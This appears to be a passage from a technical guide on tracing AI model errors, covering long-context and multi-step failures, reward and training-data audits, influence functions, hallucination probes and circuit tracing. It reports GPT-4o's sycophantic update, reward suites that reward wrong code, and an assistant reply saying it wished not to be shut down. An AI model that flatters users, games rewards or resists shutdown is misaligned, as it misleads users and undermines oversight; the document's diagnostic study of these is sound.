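Harder tests give mixed results. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a maths problem at the end or in the middle of 64,000 tokens of other solved problems. Moving the problem to the middle lowered the accuracy of MiMo-v2-Flash from 96% to 8%, and that of its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from 100% to 68%. The accuracy of three other recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) changed by no more than 6 points. But when the surrounding problems were shown without solutions, all four recent models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model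 and the length. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little.

The models may often have solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. A library's assistant usually receives one question, after the documents, so its accuracy may well drop less. The engineer can check whether position matters by moving the right passage to the start or end of the documents and running the input again.

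### Questions that need several steps

Answering "What element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" requires knowing that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. If the model has to answer immediately, it must look up both facts in a single pass through its layers.

Researchers have proved limits on what a transformer can do in one pass. Suppose an input lists every reader's branch and every branch's manager, and the question asks for one reader's manager. With a single layer, the query at the last token can't contain the branch's name, because that same layer has yet to look it up. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer can't reliably combine two such lists if they are large compared with the layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to L layers. It treats each layer as one round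 of messages between positions, with a fixed number of bits per message, and shows that chains of L look-ups are hard for a network with L layers.

These results don't explain why a model with dozens of layers fails at two look-ups. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* itself describes such proofs as "mere warnings". Experiments suggest a different cause. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which the network correctly found the intermediate fact, such as 86, but later layers often didn't use it. One possible reason is that the weights that would supply the next fact are in earlier layers, which the computation has already passed.

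This ability is hard to test fairly because a model may have seen the combined answer in its training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one was real.

Recent models do better on real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put questions like the one about Tesla to several models and allowed no written reasoning:

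| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 60% | 34% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 31% | 7% |

If each step had the same independent chance of success, a model that scored 60% on two-step questions would score about 46% on three-step ones, and a model that scored 31% would score about 17%. Both models scored lower than that, so an extra step seems to reduce accuracy by more than one extra chance of error would, unless the three-step questions also used harder facts. Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5, so progress isn't steady. The engineer can diagnose an error on a multi-step question by asking for each fact separately. If those answers are all right, the model has failed to combine them.

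### What written reasoning and tools relieve

Written reasoning helps most with questions that need several steps. Once the model has written "Tesla died at 86", the number is part of the input and the next pass can use it from the lowest layer, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. However, the model has to write more text. For one kind of repeated look-up, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* proves that the written reasoning must grow at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size, so a problem 100 times larger needs at least roughly ten times as much.

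To answer a question about letters, the model can first spell the word out, which usually gives each letter its own token. In Larni and colleagues' test, turning on written reasoning raised accuracy on words of six or more tokens from 46.2% to 75%, but it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. A calculator or a line of code is more reliable, provided that the model passes it the right characters, because it works on the characters themselves.

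Repeating the important text at the end of the input can reduce position effects. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the problem at the end of 8,000-token inputs, all nine models came within 4 points of their usual accuracy. A model can do something similar by quoting the relevant passage before it answers, though it must find the passage first.

Reasoning helps less when a question reverses a fact the model learned. To work out whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer was, a model could list actors and recall each one's mother, but this works only if the list includes Tom Cruise. Retrieval is a better remedy because models can reverse a fact that is in the input.

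### Testing whether an error is architectural

An error is architectural if it persists when developers change the training data and model size but disappears when they change the architecture or tokenizer. Very few studies vary all four, but together the available studies allow a rough judgment of whether each kind of error is architectural.

Letter errors respond strongly to size and data. In one family of Qwen models, accuracy at counting the letters in a word rose from 69.8% to 88.0% to 95.8% as the model grew from 2 to 9 to 27 billion weights. *Bolmo* (2025) separates the effect of the data from that of the tokenizer, using a test of spelling and similar tasks:

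| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3, original | 56.9 |
| Olmo 3, with extra training | 72.9 |
| Bolmo, a version that reads single bytes, with the same extra training | 78.6 |

The extra training, which included a small share of spelling exercises (about 0.04%), accounts for 16 of the 21.7 points gained, and replacing the tokens accounts for fewer than 6. Models without ordinary tokens also make many letter errors. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model was better than a token-based one at reassembling a word from its separate letters (91.7% against 80.6%), but worse at deciding whether a word contained a given letter (59.8% against 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%). Tokens evidently make these tasks harder, but they are not the only cause of the errors.

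The reversal failure comes closest to passing the test. Berglund and colleagues found it in every size of GPT-3 they tried, and adding other facts in both orders didn't help. Changing the training objective, the task that training rewards, removes most of it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next token. Changing Llama's objective raised its accuracy by about 70 points, so transformer layers don't prevent a model from learning both directions. However, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that training must require the model to predict A itself, and that the network then seems to store the two directions as separate entries. Since people choose the objective, the failure is a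 design error as well as a learned one.

The architecture creates the tendency to favour some positions in the input, and training affects how much of it remains. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that more training on long texts reduced the weakness in the middle. Model size affects which positions are favoured. The smallest Llama 2 model that Liu and colleagues tested favoured only the end of the input, while the two larger ones also favoured the beginning. They also tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input without a causal mask. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position when inputs were no longer than those it had trained on. On longer inputs, its accuracy was higher at the beginning and end than in the middle, which can't be explained by a causal mask because the model reads its input without one.

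The limit on composition comes from the architecture when a model must work through a long enough chain in a single pass, because the proofs hold for any training data. But two results suggest that much of the failure on ordinary two-step questions depends on how the model learned the facts, which more varied training text might improve. Gemini 3 Pro gets nearly twice as many of these questions right as Opus 4 does, and the models trained on invented facts could combine a new fact with a real one but not with another new one.

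## Tracing an error to training data and rewards

Once the earlier checks have ruled out faulty hardware, poor instructions, bad documents, and questions that involve counting letters or chaining facts, the remaining possibility is training. The developer chose the text the model learned from and the rewards that were later used to adjust its weights. A library that rents its model can't examine either, because only the developer has the training text and the reward scores.

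OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of such a search. It explains how the company found out why its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, used more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began counting the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked for those words to be included. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming until use of the words jumped again with GPT-5.4.

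The company then looked at where the mentions occurred. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt, and the one for "Nerdy" asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore much higher with this personality than without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI points out that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But a ratio of 78 doesn't prove that training was responsible. The prompt alone might lead the model to mention creatures, and people who choose a nerdy personality might ask more questions about fantasy games.

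OpenAI then examined the rewards from reinforcement learning by comparing the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing either word.

A reward with no leaning would come out near 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 leaning towards creatures. A fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 21 tosses about 1.3% of the time. If the company compared ten rewards and picked the most lopsided, chance would produce a result like this about 13% of the time. However, this reward belonged to the personality where the mentions clustered, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

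The comparison still doesn't establish that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were livelier in general, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word in a few hundred answers and scoring both versions would settle this. The cause of the higher score makes little difference to the outcome of training, though, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't affect the score.

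The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain the other third of the mentions. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate tripled from 4% to 12% with the prompt, it might have tripled from 0.05% to 0.15% without it. The rate with the prompt would still be 80 times the rate without it, so a habit can look confined to one personality when it is also growing without that personality's prompt.

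Finally, OpenAI searched the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from sample conversations. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as samples, so a word that a reward has made common can reappear in the samples. GPT-5.5's data contained many samples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and the search also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so the matches have to be read as well as counted.

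OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. Training a second copy without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but the company doesn't report doing so. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did something similar with small open models, training each to mention goblins under one fixed system prompt and then counting mentions under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", a small Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. When the training prompt was a playful mentor, the habit mostly didn't spread, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

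Zhao and colleagues propose that all prompts share a default persona. In their account, if a prompt produces nearly the same internal activity as no prompt, training under it changes this shared persona, so the habit spreads. Across 15 prompts and four habits, a habit tended to stay better confined when the training prompt's internal activity was further from the default (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for a Llama model). The experiment makes OpenAI's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Zhao and colleagues trained their models on sample answers full of goblins, while the habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward.

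### From a habit of style to an error of fact

The investigation into goblin metaphors concerned an error of style, but it is also relevant to errors of fact because rewards change a model's weights in the same way whatever they favour. Rewarding confident wording or agreement can make false statements more common, much as scoring that rewards guessing does.

Errors of fact are harder to trace. "Goblin" is a single word that rarely belongs in an answer about tax, so a simple search finds nearly every case. Searching for a false closing time works less well, because the error can appear in many wordings and "5 p.m." is the right answer for thousands of other buildings. The developer first has to define something a program can count, such as how often the model agrees with a false statement in the question. The developer can then make the same comparison, checking whether the reward scores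 true or false answers to one question higher.

This kind of check is easiest where a program can test the answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on short coding tasks, where the reward comes from passing a set of tests. Some bad programs passed the original tests, so the researchers compared those tests with a stricter set. For one family of models, they audited all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and about half were actually wrong. A small check before training, using 16 sample answers per task, predicted quite well which tasks would wrongly give rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80).

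The models received 8.37 points more reward when trained with the original tests than with the strict ones, but their ability on new tasks didn't measurably change over 400 training steps. So when an audit finds a faulty reward, the developer still has to show that it caused the errors users see.

### The sycophantic update of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. This habit, known as sycophancy, leads to factual errors when the user is wrong. A reader who writes "Eastgate closes at five on Fridays, doesn't it?" might get a yes even if it doesn't.

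According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular, and their relative weights shape the model. The update examined in the article added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

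An invented example shows how this can happen without a fault in any one signal. Two answers to the reader's question get a score from the primary signal and another from predicted clicks:

| | Primary score | Click score | Total if clicks count for 20% | Total if clicks count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"No, it closes at 8"** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| **"Yes, at 5"** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

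The scores themselves don't change, but once clicks count for more than 40%, training favours the false answer. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

The results of OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

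The trial was also a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well. OpenAI also admits that it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block releases directly. It promised to treat hallucination and similar problems as reasons to stop future launches.

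OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The restoration removed the sycophantic weights, but it undid every change in the update at once, so it couldn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account names more causes and adds that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account reports training runs that each left out one of the changes.

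In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) compares the longer account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The comparison fits the timeline and the promised reforms, but the account doesn't isolate the cause, so its diagnosis is less complete than those in Anthropic's reports on its serving bugs.

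### Auditing the rewards

Many rewards come from a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. In the usual version, the probability that people choose answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores until they match the recorded choices. If raters often chose the answer that agreed with the user, agreement raises an answer's score whether or not the answer is true. Suppose truth adds 1.0 to the score and agreement adds 1.2. A false answer that agrees with the user then scores higher than a true one that doesn't, and the predicted probability that a rater would choose the false answer is 55%.

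An audit looks for such points by changing one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It compares reward models' choices with people's and looks for the source of the difference in the models' training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests for errors of fact more directly, by presenting reward models with flattering but wrong answers and measuring how often they still choose correctly. A standard reward model was vulnerable to such answers.

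These audits require someone to guess the feature in advance, which is hard when the feature is as unexpected as goblins. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the guessing. It proposed six specific features that might be earning undeserved points, using only 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model. The researchers used such findings to retrain three reward models, which improved on tests for these faults while largely keeping their general ability.

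Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that if a developer penalises long answers, training may push the model towards agreement and expressed confidence instead, because reward models tend to reward these features together. It also lists known biases that directly affect accuracy, including overconfidence and a preference for invented supporting details. Developers therefore need to measure the other features again after correcting one.

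### Searching the training text for exact matches

When an error may have come from a document rather than a reward, the simplest approach is to search the training text for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models of Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

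Reading all the training text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool sorts every position in the text in advance, alphabetically by what follows it. To find a phrase, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest stretch starting there that also occurs in the training text. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each.

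Once the index exists, tracing an answer takes an average of only 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics chips, but the index needs 40 terabytes of fast disk space.

Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes a factual error. A model with 13 billion weights gave August 2023 as the end date of its knowledge, but its pretraining text stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in examples from the later stages of training, and Ai2 removed text about such dates from the corresponding data for a larger model. This error is closer to the library's problem than the goblins are. But Ai2 says only that the model "may have learned" the date there, and it gives no count of false dates before and after the removal.

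Jiacheng Liu, who led the work, told GeekWire that other false claims can come from documents that are wrong. A document that was accurate when written can also become outdated. Ai2 notes that even a recent copy of the web includes outdated pages, and that removing near-duplicates can make it unclear which version remains. A new model could learn Eastgate's old closing time this way.

A match doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against reading matches as causes, although the Olmo 3 announcement, which Willison quoted in November 2025, promises that the tool can show "not only what the model is doing, but why". If the assistant writes "closes at 5 p.m. on Fridays", the search may return ten pages about other libraries, and any or none of them may have influenced the answer.

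The tool also misses sources that use different wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code in which the names had been changed. It worked well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it usually missed the true source, because each new name broke the match. For the architect's birthday, there may be no document to find. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model made the date up, since the training text could have given it in another format.

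### Estimating the influence of a training example

Influence functions address the causal question that a text search leaves open: how would the answer change if one example had been missing from the training data? The only direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example, and doing this for billions of examples is impossible. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

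I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the question and the answer under investigation. The list g(q) gives, for each weight, how fast the penalty on q would rise if that weight increased, and g(z) does the same for z. H describes how sharply the average penalty over all the training data curves as the weights change.

Take a network with two weights whose curvatures are 4 and 1. If g(q) = (2, −1) and g(z) = (1, −1), the influence is

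(2 × 1)/4 + (−1 × −1)/1 = 1.5

The positive result means removing z would make the answer less likely. The formula divides by the curvature because the rest of the training data constrains the first weight more tightly, so one example can't change it much.

For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have nearly 3 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation to study models of this size, but could search only a fraction of the training text.

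One example was an assistant's reply that it didn't want to be shut down and would prefer to continue existing. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words with the reply but had little to do with its subject. One described an Israeli government as having no right to "continue existing". In the model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. It shared few words with the reply, so a search for exact matches would probably have missed it.

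Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so an error may not come from any single document. A passage's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, which fits the failure to reverse facts. They studied only pretraining, so their method would have missed rewards like the one behind the goblins.

The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the penalty, which rarely happens. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the estimates by training small models on the same text with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. They then examined the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence on each fact that only the model trained on the full text had learned.

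Sentences that named both parts of the fact made up at most 35% of these top tens for one collection of text and at most 26% for Wikipedia. With one method on Wikipedia, 66% named only one part, such as Paris without France. Such sentences may still have helped the model, but a developer who deleted them to fix an error would mostly remove harmless text. The methods did better on grammar, with up to 86% for one pattern.

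Removing the supporting sentences also had a surprisingly small effect. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact, but the model's accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some wordings, and some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses. Even so, deleting the documents that state a falsehood doesn't guarantee that the model will stop repeating it.

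Checking the estimates takes a lot of computation. These experiments used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, even though the models were tiny by current standards. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that its checks by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that the estimates correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight the examples. Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could therefore pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make. For now, influence scores seem most useful for making a shortlist of examples, which the developer can then test by retraining a small model.

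### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. Retiring the personality could immediately reduce total mentions of creatures, and the drop would have been about two-thirds if its former users then saw them at the ordinary rate. The other two changes could only help models that had not yet gone through the affected training.

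GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Returning to the previous model, as with GPT-4o, wouldn't have removed the habit, because GPT-5.4 had it too. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

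An instruction can cover a handful of words much more easily than an unknown number of false facts. For false facts, it would be better to stop the habit from spreading during training. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty whenever training changed how the model answered without a system prompt. In the Qwen model, mentions of goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high, at 61.0%. The penalty has to be in place from the start of training, before anyone knows which habit it will be needed for.

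## Tracing an error inside the network

If a search of the training text can't explain why the library's assistant gave "14 March" as the birthday of Eastgate's architect, a developer who has the weights can still examine what the network computes as it produces that answer. Reading the code won't reveal the error, because the same code does the multiplying and adding for both right and wrong answers. The weights differ from model to model, but nobody can tell what a single weight does from its value, such as 0.0173.

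The developer can inspect the activations, the numbers that the network computes from a particular input. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each. Each neuron produces one activation per token, so there are 348,160 activations for every token. Few neurons have a single meaning, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore also look for directions, patterns across many activations. Some train a second network to break the activations down into features, units that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name.

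The developer can also change an activation and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes, the activation probably helped cause the error.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether an answer is false. To train one, a developer asks the model thousands of questions with known answers, records the activations and whether each answer was right, and fits a weight to each recorded number. The usual formula is

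P(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where x is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. For example, if the activations are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and b is −0.3, the sum is 0.8 and the probability is 69%.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on six open models, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in 1,000 kept a nonzero weight, and the researchers named the ones that predicted false answers H-neurons. The table shows the probes' accuracy for three of the models, with the accuracy of probes that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

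| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

The probes were trained only on trivia, so the other two columns show how they did on unfamiliar kinds of questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, the Llama 3.1 8B probe did worse than random neurons, although Gao and colleagues describe the results as robust.

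Other tests on new subjects have been less encouraging. They use a measure called AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports results for probes trained on six subjects in five small models, with each probe tested on all six subjects. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a probe had learned from and 0.563 on the others. The subjects also differed in the kind of task, which may explain part of the drop. Two of the tasks were judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting insecure code, where a wrong label isn't a hallucination in the usual sense.

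In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used only factual questions and got mixed results. A probe trained on trivia scored an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, but one trained on biomedical questions scored only 0.626 on trivia. So the library would have to test any probe on questions about its own branches.

When errors are rare, most of the answers a probe flags as wrong may be right, as with an imperfect grading program. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a probe that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones will flag 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones.

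### Neurons tied to hallucination

A probe finds activity that accompanies false answers, but that activity may not cause them. To test whether it does, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the models answered. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, rely on a misleading passage, abandon a right answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions, though the trend had some dips.

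Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means saying something false, rather than storing falsehoods themselves. If so, over-compliance may help cause both an invented birthday and a sycophantic "yes" about Eastgate's closing time.

Cavus and colleagues published a partial replication in September 2026. They tested Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and MedGemma 4B, a medical variant. Their probes could again detect false answers, with an AUROC for Gemma of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches. But they left out questions that the model got right on some of its ten attempts and wrong on others. They also claim to exceed some of the original results, although they compare AUROC with accuracy, two measures that aren't interchangeable.

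The effect of changing the neurons was much weaker. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly:

| | Unchanged | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B, trivia** | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| **MedGemma 4B, biomedical** | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching off Gemma's H-neurons lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, but switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4, so only about 1 point of the drop seems specific to the H-neurons. Any drop may seem odd, since these neurons are linked to hallucination. Accuracy may have fallen because the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that declined more often would look less accurate. General damage to the model could also explain the drop, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for it. They also didn't repeat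 the experiments on false premises and sycophancy, so the evidence linking H-neurons to over-compliance still comes from the original paper.

The replication also casts doubt on whether these neurons are special. The probes selected 22 neurons in Gemma across the three sets of questions, and 19 of them had activations that closely followed those of some neuron outside the selection (a correlation above 0.7). A probe that favours few neurons will pick one from such a group more or less arbitrarily, and refitting it on resampled data often gave a different selection. No neuron was selected for all three sets. Like Watson's overlapping scorers, the selected neurons can carry useful information that other components also carry.

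### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find where a network recalls a fact. It has three steps, which *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes as three runs of the model. The figures here are from an example in Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

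1. Clean run: the model receives "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Corrupted run: the developer adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.
3. Restored run: the developer keeps the noise but puts back the clean activations at one token and one layer (in practice, often several neighbouring layers). The rest of the network then runs as usual.

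If the third run raises the probability to 40%, the restored activations have recovered (40 − 0.1) / (92.3 − 0.1), or 43%, of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the run for every token and layer shows which activations carry the fact.

To confirm their map, Meng and colleagues inserted new facts by changing weights at different places in the network. The changes worked best at the last token of the subject, and those around the 18th layer carried over best to other wordings. They had found the same region by causal tracing, so they concluded that they understood where the network stores facts.

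To trace a wrong answer, the developer can instead follow the probability of the false word, such as "5" for Eastgate's closing time. This is less promising for the architect's birthday, because if the model never learned a date, there may be no stored fact to find, only a slight preference for one date over the other 364.

### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues checked individual facts, using 652 that the open model GPT-J completed correctly. Hase and colleagues edited the model's weights to replace each fact with a false one, tried this at nine layers, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

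If tracing showed where to edit, edits at a layer should work better on facts that tracing had found there. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, they worked slightly less well (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

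These percentages look more dramatic than they are, because the edits' success varied little from layer to layer. At every layer except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore replace a fact even at a layer where tracing finds little sign of it, probably because residual connections let a strong enough addition at almost any layer outweigh what the other layers supply.

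Hase and colleagues then tried several other editing tasks. In the task most like causal tracing, the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. So a developer who has located an error still has to experiment to find where changing the weights will correct it.

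### Attribution graphs

A causal trace shows where information is, but not what the network does with it. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence each other on the way to one particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at Anthropic build one:

1. They train a second network to imitate the output of the model's neurons, using features of which only a few are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.
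2. They label features by reading the texts in which each one is active.
3. For one question, they compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the scores for the next token. The contribution is the feature's activation times the weight of the connection. An activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 add 1.5, while a weight of −0.5 subtracts 1.5.
4. They remove the features that matter least, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller and leaves about 80% of the behaviour explained.
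5. They strengthen or suppress some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is needed because the graph describes the imitation, which might reach the same answer by a different route from the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas.

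### Declining to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku about Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about. When they gave it the start of a sentence about which sport he plays, without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

The graph suggests that declining is the default. A group of features labelled "can't answer" is active when the model declines, and features that respond to almost any chat with a user switch this group on. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further. When the question concerns Michael Jordan instead, his name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model name a sport. The researchers tried four names, two of them in questions about sport and two in questions about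 research papers:

| Name in the question | "Known answer" features | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Too weak to stop a refusal | Declines |
| Michael Jordan | Active | "Basketball", which is right |
| Josh Batson | Inactive | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Names a paper he didn't write |

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the model's "known answer" features for the question about Batkin. The model stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words like "Underspecified".

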